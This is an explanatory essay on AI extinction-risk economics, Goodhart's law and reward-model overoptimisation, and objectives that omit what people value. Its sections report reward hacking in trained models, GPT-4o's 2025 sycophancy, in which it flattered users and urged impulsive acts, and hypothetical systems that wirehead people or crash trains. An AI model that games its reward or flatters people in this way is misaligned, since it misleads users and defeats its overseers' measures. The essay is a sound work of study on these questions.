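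With logarithmic utility, v(c) rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before v(c) reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and by then the cumulative risk of extinction is about one in three. With a curvature of 2, society should stop running the AI after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent and the cumulative risk is 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, society shouldn't run the AI at all with either kind of utility. Jones calls these annual risks "completely made up", so his results show how the answer depends on the assumptions, but don't estimate the real danger.

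Jones points out that poor people would be more willing to gamble than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption. They would want to run the AI even at an annual risk of 2 per cent until their consumption had risen by about 71 per cent. A planner who uses the average person's consumption hides this disagreement.

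In Jones's second model, society decides once whether to deploy AI, and the entire extinction risk comes at that moment. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and life expectancy is 100. Jones calculates the highest acceptable risk if AI raises growth to 10 per cent, or if it brings a "singularity" in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. He repeats the calculation for an AI that also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200.

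| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2, even infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of only 7.1 per cent, half the limit in the simplified gamble, because ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the same benefit without the risk. With logarithmic utility (a curvature of 1), any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that result unappealing, and many economists assume a curvature above 1.

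Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, changes Jones's first model so that the economy keeps growing by 2 per cent a year when the AI is off. This makes running the AI a less attractive gamble. In one example, the best length of time to run it falls from 37 years to 15.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also prefer a curvature above 1 but urge caution about results from such models, because one number determines how the planner treats existential risk, how patient the planner is and how much weight it gives to equality between generations. A planner might reasonably want to be cautious about extinction without accepting the levels of patience and concern for equality that come with it. Economists have mostly estimated curvature from much smaller risks, so applying it to extinction is a large extrapolation.

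### Longer lives

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because they don't have the same diminishing returns as consumption. At a curvature of 2, people today already have six-sevenths of the utility that unlimited consumption could give them, but in Jones's model another year of life is worth as much as the one before. Halving the death rate makes the future about a third more valuable, which is enough to justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction even if extra consumption adds little.

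This result comes partly from the total rule. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster. Houlden adds population growth to the first model, which makes the role of population clearer. If AI increases the population by 1 per cent for each year it runs, this cancels an annual extinction risk of 1 per cent, because the expected number of people stays the same. A planner maximising the average wellbeing of people alive at any time would gain nothing from the extra people.

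Jones checks whether his result depends on faster population growth by imagining a world where the same number of people are born every year. Doubling the length of their lives doubles the number alive at any time, and a planner maximising total wellbeing without discounting would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction for that. The average wellbeing of the people alive wouldn't change, but each person would have twice as much over a lifetime. Anyone using an average rule therefore also has to specify whether it averages over moments or whole lives.

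Giving more weight to the future can make the planner more cautious or much less cautious. Jones considers a case where AI brings infinite consumption and curvature is 2. Lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable extinction risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lives stay the same length, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because the benefits of longer lives extend over a far larger future.

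Jones acknowledges that his planner treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse because it also prevents everything that would have come afterwards, and a planner who agreed would accept less risk.

### Whose wellbeing counts

Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping their death rate at that of healthy young adults. If the choice is between launching it now and never launching it, a launch raises life expectancy when:

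(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk of universal death below about 97 per cent. If success extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as one next year. With the 3 per cent annual discount rate that Bostrom uses in later versions of his model, the same life expectancies give a limit of about 44 per cent. He also recognises that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. When he allows for this reluctance, for discounting and for safety improving over time, waiting is often better than launching immediately, though usually for no more than a few years. He says his results don't imply a particular policy.

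According to Bostrom, a rule that gives priority to the worse off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But the planner has to decide who is worse off. Old people are worse off if what matters is how many years people have left, while young people are worse off if it is how many years they have already had. Bostrom rejects the second view. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. If there is only one dose, he argues, the 10-year-old doesn't have a stronger claim to it just from having lived fewer years.

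In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. Bostrom says he is setting them aside for later work, but Häggström thinks the omission makes the paper dangerous if policymakers take it as a guide. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth* makes a similar objection to Jones's model, and asks whether digital people would count and whether wealth would have diminishing returns for them if they could modify and copy themselves.

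Counting future people can change a policy even when present people already have strong reasons to support it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 1 per cent and that enough spending could halve it. Counting only people alive today, he finds that society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the risk. If he also counts one future generation as large as the present population, the figure rises to 29.5 per cent.

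These figures depend heavily on whether the spending works. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending for the present population averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. But in a third of the simulations, the best choice is to spend nothing, because the risk is very low or too hard to reduce.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Even if a launch raised everyone's life expectancy, most people might refuse to accept a large risk of death in exchange for a chance of living for centuries. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

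## How measures of happiness fail under strong optimisation

Rules for adding up wellbeing assume the planner knows how well each person's life is going. A real planner would have only a measure of it, such as a survey score, a count of approving clicks or a language model's estimate. A measure that is good enough for comparing countries can still be a poor target for optimisation.

### Goodhart's law

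The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. A later wording is better known: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when it is optimised. Anyone who selects on a noisy measure also selects for the noise (regressional Goodhart). Strong selection can lead to extreme conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal (extremal). Acting on the measure can break the causal link that made it informative (causal). People with goals of their own can game the measure (adversarial). Several of these failures often occur together.

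### Selecting on noise

Suppose a government tries 1,000 small programmes, surveys the participants and expands the programme with the largest gain in life satisfaction. That programme is probably better than average, but its participants probably also gave unusually high answers by chance.

Let V be a programme's true value, X the error in the survey and U = V + X the measured score. Assume that V and X are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and the same variance. If we know only that they add up to u, we have no reason to credit one with more of the total than the other, so each has the same expected value:

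E[V | U = u] = E[X | U = u] = u/2

The programme's expected true value is half its score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a more general formula covers errors of any size. With means of zero, it is:

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If the error has three times the variance of the true value, only a quarter of the score is real.

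Choosing the programme with the highest score still helps when the scores contain errors, and testing more programmes helps further. Suppose the programmes' true effects and the errors each have a standard deviation of 0.1 points of life satisfaction. The highest-scoring of ten programmes will score about 0.22 on average and have a true effect of about 0.11. The highest-scoring of 1,000 will score about 0.46 and have a true effect of about 0.23. A government that could see the true effects could choose a programme from the same 1,000 with an effect of about 0.32.

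*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a statistician can adjust each score for its likely error. Suppose average life satisfaction across places has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and individual answers within each place have a standard deviation of 2. A village scores 8.0 from ten answers and a town scores 7.4 from 1,000. After the adjustment, the best estimates are 7.2 for the village and 7.4 for the town, so the town is probably happier. The adjustment prevents many bad choices, but it can't supply information that the survey didn't collect.

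### Heavy tails

The halving rule depends on errors following a bell curve, where very large values are extremely rare. Human height roughly follows a bell curve, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Wealth has a heavy-tailed distribution, which means extreme values are much more common, and some people are many thousands of times richer than average.

Suppose the true value V still follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the error X follows a heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom. A score above 10 could come from an enormous true value, an enormous error or a fairly large value of each. An error above 10 occurs about once in 940 cases, while a true value above 10 occurs less than once in 10²³. Almost every score above 10 therefore comes from one huge error, and the true value behind it is close to ordinary.

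| Options selected | Expected true value, normal error of equal variance | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above 2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Scores above 4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Scores above 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| Scores above 20 | 10 | 0.15 |

With heavy-tailed errors, mild selection helps but stronger selection gives back nearly all of the gain. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens in general:

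E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

In the limit, choosing the options with the highest scores is no better than choosing at random. The theorem has several conditions. The error must be independent of the true value, which must have a finite average. The error must be "subexponential", which roughly means that when two errors add up to a very large number, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. And the true value's tail must be much lighter than the error's, so that for some p greater than 1:

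tᵖ × Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) → 0

A companion theorem covers errors that have very light tails and are independent of the true value. If the true value has no upper limit, stronger selection brings unlimited gains.

In these cases, strong selection leaves people no better or worse off than a random choice would. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, optimising the measure too far harms the goal. They prove that the form also depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal.

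### A common safeguard

To train a language model on human feedback, developers often first train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model makes mistakes, developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure that distance by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions.

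Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail if the rewards are heavy-tailed. For example, a language model could answer as before 999 times in 1,000, and the other time give an answer that the reward model wrongly scores at 10,000. Its average reward would rise by about 10, although its answers were no better and its behaviour had hardly changed. With heavy tails, such answers are common enough in the original model that making them slightly more frequent adds almost nothing to the penalty. This result doesn't require the errors to be independent of the true value.

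Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. When they searched for text with extreme scores, they found only small gains. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and they expect that errors in future reward models may be heavy-tailed.

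Light tails are also not enough, because errors in practice probably depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues construct a case that a survey can illustrate. Suppose the survey measures very happy and very unhappy people exactly, and everyone else correctly on average but with a lot of noise. The highest scores then go almost entirely to people in the middle, so selecting for ever higher scores would never find the happiest people.

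A life satisfaction rating stops at 10, so it can't have a heavy tail, and this limits how much one error can mislead an optimiser. An AI system's estimate of wellbeing need not have such a cap. Even with a cap, if the optimiser can bring everyone's rating to 10, the rating no longer distinguishes a person with a good life from one who has learned to answer 10.

### Extreme conditions

A measure that is accurate for ordinary lives can be badly wrong for unusual ones. Suppose, for illustration, that spending h hours a day with friends changes life satisfaction by 0.3h − 0.03h² points, and that everyone surveyed spends three hours or less. Within that range the curve is almost straight, and a statistician might summarise it as 0.2 points an hour. An optimiser using that summary would fill all 16 waking hours with friends, for a predicted gain of more than 3 points. The actual result would be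 a loss of nearly 3 points, and the best choice would have been five hours.

Here the relationship was the same everywhere, but the statistician had simplified it. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe cases where the relationship itself changes beyond some point, such as a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. A happiness scale has a similar problem at the top, since someone who already answers 10 cannot report that life has improved.

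*Embedded Agency* compares noise to interpolation and extreme conditions to extrapolation. Extreme conditions are harder to anticipate because a system can behave well until it becomes powerful enough to leave the familiar range.

### Broken causation and gaming

Happy people smile more, so a shop manager could estimate how content her staff are by counting smiles. If she then orders them to smile, the count rises, but they may be no happier. A national statistics office could similarly raise reported happiness by reordering its questionnaire, since question order has changed people's answers in the past. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this kind of failure can happen without any mistake about the facts. The manager may understand how smiling relates to mood, but her order still makes smiles uninformative.

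A measure can stop being useful even when an intervention succeeds. Good health makes people more satisfied and also lets them walk more, so a planner could use step counts as a rough guide to satisfaction. If the planner makes everyone healthy, satisfaction and step counts will both rise. After that, step counts will depend mostly on other things, such as whether someone delivers letters or drives a bus, and a planner who keeps trying to raise them will waste effort.

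Once money depends on a happiness score, people have a reason to manipulate it. Suppose a government pays a bonus to head teachers whose pupils report the highest life satisfaction. A head could earn the bonus by making the school kinder, or by telling pupils about it just before the survey and suggesting that the unhappiest stay at home that day. If the government instead sends extra funds to unhappy districts, residents gain by giving low answers. The social scientist Donald Campbell warned that the more people use an indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures".

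Manheim and Garrabrant also retell a story, possibly a legend, in which the British in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. This breeding differs from ordinary cheating because the reward itself gave the breeders their goal.

### Reward models optimised too far

AI researchers can study how a proxy fails in more detail than economists can, because they can build an artificial "truth" to compare it with. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022 with models based on GPT-3, which are now several generations old. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then optimised language models against these smaller reward models.

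The true score, from the large reward model, rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. In one method, called best-of-n, the researchers generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true score followed this curve:

R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the gain from optimising is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it accurately predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model step by step to earn more reward, gave a similar formula in which log d replaces the second d.

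If well-behaved noise had been the only problem, the true score would have kept rising, only more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extreme conditions, where the proxy stops tracking the true score. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are usually better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger reward models, and ones trained on more data, were more robust.

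This seems to conflict with the light-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues found, since such errors should allow unlimited gains if they are also independent. They favour the explanation that the errors aren't independent, because answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes also tend to be worse in other ways.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse.

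Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far it is worth optimising with a given amount of human feedback. In their mathematical model, the largest possible gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

Once the KL divergence the developer allows exceeds about the logarithm of the number of comparisons between answers, more optimisation can't help, however the developer uses the data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 41 per cent. The formula behind these limits closely fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human raters, with up to 300,000 comparisons.

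In all these experiments with a stand-in for human judgement, the stand-in's scores are correct by definition, whereas real raters can prefer an answer that is bad for them. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and it is also the main problem when companies use engagement or approval to measure whether people are well served.

### Engagement and what people say they want

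Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would engage with each tweet, for example by replying or lingering on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether this gave users what they say they want. In February 2023, for each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets in random order, without knowing which was which.

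Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than those in the other set, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm chose tweets that were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more tweets that were hostile to the other political side. After reading its political tweets, users felt worse about their political opponents. They also reported more of all four emotions measured, including happiness.

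In these results, engagement was on average a usable proxy for what people value, but it was a bad one for politics, where anger holds attention. Twitter's own tests found that its ranking made people spend longer on the site, so a company that looked only at time spent would have missed the problem.

Milli and colleagues also reordered the tweets by users' stated preferences. The new feed was less angry and made readers happier. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from readers' political opponents and fewer attacks on the readers' own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preferences may therefore make feeds more one-sided.

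The study compared timelines at a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It can't show whether the ranking changed anyone's attitudes permanently. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram lasting up to three months found no significant effect on political hostility, but the question is still open for newer feeds. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users with the users' stated values. They attribute the mismatch to tensions within engagement itself, and describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for people's values.

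### A chatbot trained on approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

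OpenAI had added a reward to GPT-4o's training based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press after an answer. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the buttons are informative in ordinary use. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so once OpenAI trained on the buttons, the model could earn reward by agreeing. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

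OpenAI's tests were vulnerable to the same mistake. The few users who tried the update seemed to like it, and most of the automated evaluations looked good, but the company had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Managers launched it anyway because of the users' positive response, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

This is the clearest public case of a widely used AI system getting worse because its developer trained it on approval. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its own explanation an early assessment, so the evidence for that cause isn't conclusive. The case also shows the value of an independent check, because a few testers using their own judgement noticed something that the company's measurements had not detected, and the company could still reverse the update.

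### How flattery affects people

Flattery is common beyond that update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading language models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or try to repair it. The 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* suggests this happened because the flattering answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or how that person might see it.

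Participants nevertheless trusted the flattering model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to want to use it again. Fortune (2026) reports that they rated flattering and unflattering answers as about equally objective, so many may not have noticed the flattery. Telling them the answers came from an AI made no difference, according to The Decoder.

A company that trained a model to raise any of those ratings would therefore reward it for flattery. The researchers measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, but didn't follow their relationships or life satisfaction over time. Some users may also have deserved the support they got. But collecting more ratings won't fix the measure if people can't tell which advice is flattery.

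### Fixed smiles and pleasure electrodes

In today's cases, people can still complain when the measure goes wrong. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what a far more capable system might do with such a goal. He describes "perverse instantiation", in which a system satisfies the literal terms of its goal in a way its programmers never intended. A system whose goal is to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one whose goal is to make people happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

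No existing system could do this, so these stories are arguments about what a goal permits. They assume only that the system pursues the goal as written, that the grotesque option scores higher than any decent one, and that the system can carry it out. A weak system told to make people smile would have to tell jokes. Its developers could test it for years without seeing anything wrong, because it couldn't yet paralyse people's faces into smiles.

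The two examples show different failures. The example of the paralysed faces shows a faulty measure, since nobody thinks that wellbeing consists of smiling. A system that could perfectly measure how people felt would have no reason to paralyse their faces.

The electrodes are harder to classify. If they produced only a craving for more stimulation, as in Parfit's example of the addictive drug, the system would again have a faulty measure of pleasure. If they produced lifelong bliss, a simple hedonist would have no grounds for calling the result a failure. Anyone who still considers it a failure objects to hedonism itself, and a more accurate measure of pleasure would only make the outcome more certain.

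### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, sets aside the question of measurement. The machine gives people whatever experiences they would most like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float unaware in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things, not just experience doing them. If he is right, something besides experience matters to us.

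By assumption, the experiences in the tank are as good as they seem, so the problem can't be a faulty measure of experience. Life satisfaction surveys wouldn't reveal the problem either, because a person who falsely believes she has written a great novel might sincerely rate her life 10 out of 10.

Hedonists reply that people's reluctance to plug in doesn't prove that they would be worse off inside. They might be afraid that the machine would break down, or prefer the life they know. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. Many chose to stay, which weakens Nozick's argument, since people who cared only about reality would all have left. But many others chose to leave, which is hard to explain if they cared only about how their lives felt.

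The argument against making happiness an optimiser's only objective doesn't depend on that dispute. A planner maximising pleasant experience would put everyone in the experience machine, even those who would refuse, while one maximising fulfilled desires might avoid the machine but could change what people desire. So correcting a faulty measure isn't enough unless the theory of wellbeing behind it is also right.

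### Understanding what people meant

The psychologist Steven Pinker and others find such scenarios incoherent. They argue that a system clever enough to rewire people's brains would surely know that this wasn't what anyone meant by "make us happy".

Bostrom answers that the system may understand perfectly well what its programmers meant by happiness, but that this doesn't change its goal, which is to make people happy as the programmers defined it. People often behave this way too. A tax adviser can explain what Parliament intended by a rule and then use its loophole. People know that evolution shaped sexual desire because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway.

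Pinker's objection has more force now than it did in 2014, because language models can follow vague instructions sensibly and developers train them to do what users mean. A developer could even make "do what we meant" the objective. But training still needs a way to score whether the system did what was meant, and the score is usually a judgement by a person or another model. The system therefore learns to do whatever gets a good score. That is usually what people meant, but it can also be something that only looks that way to the judge.

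The updated GPT-4o flattered people because its training rewarded flattery, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged it. The model could presumably have explained what flattery is and why it makes for bad advice.

The harm from optimising a flawed measure of happiness depends on how capable the system is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) examines objectives that score outcomes rather than actions, including objectives learned from data. Under the paper's assumptions, almost any such objective leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe, because a safe one would have to contain a prohibitively large amount of information. The paper also proves that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. For example, a system built to make people smile might be able to do so only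 by telling jokes.

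## What happens to resources the objective leaves out

An objective can leave out something people need entirely, which is a different problem from measuring it poorly, as a survey score may do with happiness. A growth target, for example, does not include how much a pensioner has to eat. An optimiser given that target has no reason to hurt her, but it could put the food, land and energy she needs to other uses.

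*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares gaps in AI objectives to gaps in contracts. No contract is complete, because foreseeing every eventuality is impossible or too expensive, and some terms cost too much to enforce. Sometimes people leave gaps deliberately and plan to renegotiate once they know more. Designers of AI systems face similar obstacles, so the paper advises them to expect that a system's objective will always differ from what people want. If a contract doesn't forbid a builder from dumping rubble in the neighbour's garden, the law and the hope of being hired again still discourage it. Neither would restrain an AI system that optimises only its objective.

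### A shared limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model of what happens when an optimiser's objective leaves out something people value. They describe the world as a list of attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better, but each one uses up a shared resource, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The designer gives the optimiser an objective that includes some attributes and omits at least one. The optimiser then changes the world step by step to raise its score, limited only by what is physically possible.

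Their Theorem 1 states that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the objective includes. That would increase its score, so the process would not yet have settled.

This applies whether people value an omitted attribute enormously or barely notice it, because it doesn't affect the score either way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the result "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose 100 units of a resource can go to medicine or ribbons, and a unit used for medicine does ten times as much good as one used for ribbons, however much medicine there already is. The best plan is to make no ribbons, so leaving them out of the objective does no harm.

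Leaving attributes out does cause harm in their example of a system that ranks posts and videos, whose objective includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but not content diversity or community wellbeing. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, and the total value is the sum of the attributes themselves. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and wellbeing each start at 7, and the optimiser raises revenue and engagement equally.

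| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Score on the objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, diversity falls by only about a seventh of a point for each point of revenue gained, which is a good trade. When all four attributes are at 5, the trade is one for one, and by the time revenue reaches 7, diversity falls seven times as fast as revenue rises. The score rises throughout, so a designer who watched only the score would never see a reason to stop. The optimiser uses up all the remaining diversity and wellbeing to add the last 1 per cent to its score.

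In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the total eventually fell below its starting value whichever two attributes the designer included in the objective. A weaker optimiser that could get no further than 5 would have left everyone better off. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* shows more generally that limited capabilities can keep a flawed objective useful, a result it calls Goldilocks' Law.

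### How large the loss can be

In the ranking example, the loss stops at 14.1 because diversity and wellbeing can't fall below zero. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the loss has no such limit. Pick any level of utility, however low. Optimising an incomplete objective is certain to end below that level if two conditions hold:

1. For every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach it is compact, which means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
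2. At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that, among all possible states with at least the chosen level of utility, one has the highest score. From that state, the optimiser can still raise its score by taking a little more from an omitted attribute, provided the floor is low enough. The highest scores therefore belong to states below the chosen level of utility, whatever method the optimiser uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the first condition fails, someone could write an incomplete objective that an optimiser can pursue to the limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

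For a case where the loss is unlimited, suppose machines and food share 100 units of a resource. If m units go to machines and f to food, people's utility is:

U = ln m + ln f

The optimiser's objective includes only machines.

| Machines | Food | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

The first 40 extra machines make people better off. Beyond 50 machines, each extra one does more harm than the one before. Going from 99 machines to 99.9 raises the score by less than 1 per cent but cuts the food supply by 90 per cent. Each further tenfold cut in food lowers utility by another 2.3, without limit, because food contributes to utility as ln f. Real people would starve long before the last row of the table, so the formula understates the danger when food is very scarce.

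The outcome depends on diminishing returns. If people's utility were m + f, machines would be a perfect substitute for food, and utility would stay at 100 however the optimiser divided the resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resource that increase uses. In the original example, with 99 machines and one unit of food, the sensitivity of food is 99 times that of machines. They prove that their first condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute increases. The proof assumes that utility and resource use are each a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and that an extra unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of the resource.

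Most things people need have diminishing returns, so that part of the model is realistic. The assumption that every attribute draws on one shared resource is more doubtful.

### Objectives that include everything

A designer might hope to avoid the problem by including every attribute, even if only roughly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth, in a 2026 review, praised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result but objected that they considered only objectives that omit attributes. Neth suggested studying objectives that include every attribute in simplified form.

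Some simplified objectives are no safer. Suppose the designer of the machine-building system includes food by writing the objective 2m + f. Each unit of the resource still adds twice as much to the score when used for machines as when used for food, so the optimiser leaves no food. The designer has treated machines as a substitute for food at a fixed rate, however little food is left. The objective ln m + 0.01 ln f has the right shape but gives food too little weight. With this objective, the optimiser leaves about one unit of food and people's utility is 4.6.

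Cross and colleagues call an objective catastrophic if optimising it without limit is certain to drive what people value to its lowest possible level. They prove that an objective can be catastrophic even if it is wrong about only one state of the world, assuming that the number of possible states is finite and that people regard none of them as perfect.

They illustrate this with a railway junction where an AI system controls two switches. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to making one of them turn, and 0 to making both turn, because the trains would then crash. The system gives the same values to the three safe settings but gives the crash a value of 1, so it crashes the trains even though it is right about three-quarters of the settings. With 20 switches there would be more than a million settings, and a mistake about a single one could be enough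 to cause a crash.

These are worst cases, and many mistakes are harmless. If the system gave the crash a value of 0.5, it would be wrong about just as many settings but would still send both trains straight on. Cross and colleagues also find that more mistakes are tolerable if people regard many states as perfect. But because an optimiser searches for the highest score, the mistakes most likely to matter are those that give a bad state a very high score.

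### Saving for the sake of output

Economists faced a version of this problem when they asked how much a country should save. The Solow-Swan model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the mid-1950s, describes an economy that makes one good, which people can consume or invest as capital, such as machinery. More capital per worker raises output, but each addition raises it less than the last.

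Suppose output per worker is the cube root of capital per worker, k. In a competitive economy, owners of capital would then receive a third of all income. Suppose also that depreciation and growth in the workforce together reduce capital per worker by 10 per cent a year unless new investment replaces it. If people save a fraction s of output, capital settles at the level where investment just covers this loss:

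s × k^(1/3) = 0.1 × k

Output per worker is then √(10s), and workers and owners together consume (1 − s) × √(10s).

| Share of output saved | Output per worker | Consumption per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| One-third | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| 90% | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 3.16 | 0 |

A planner maximising consumption would save a third of output, while one maximising output would save all of it, leaving people nothing to consume. Raising the saving rate from 90 to 100 per cent increases output by only 5 per cent but eliminates all remaining consumption.

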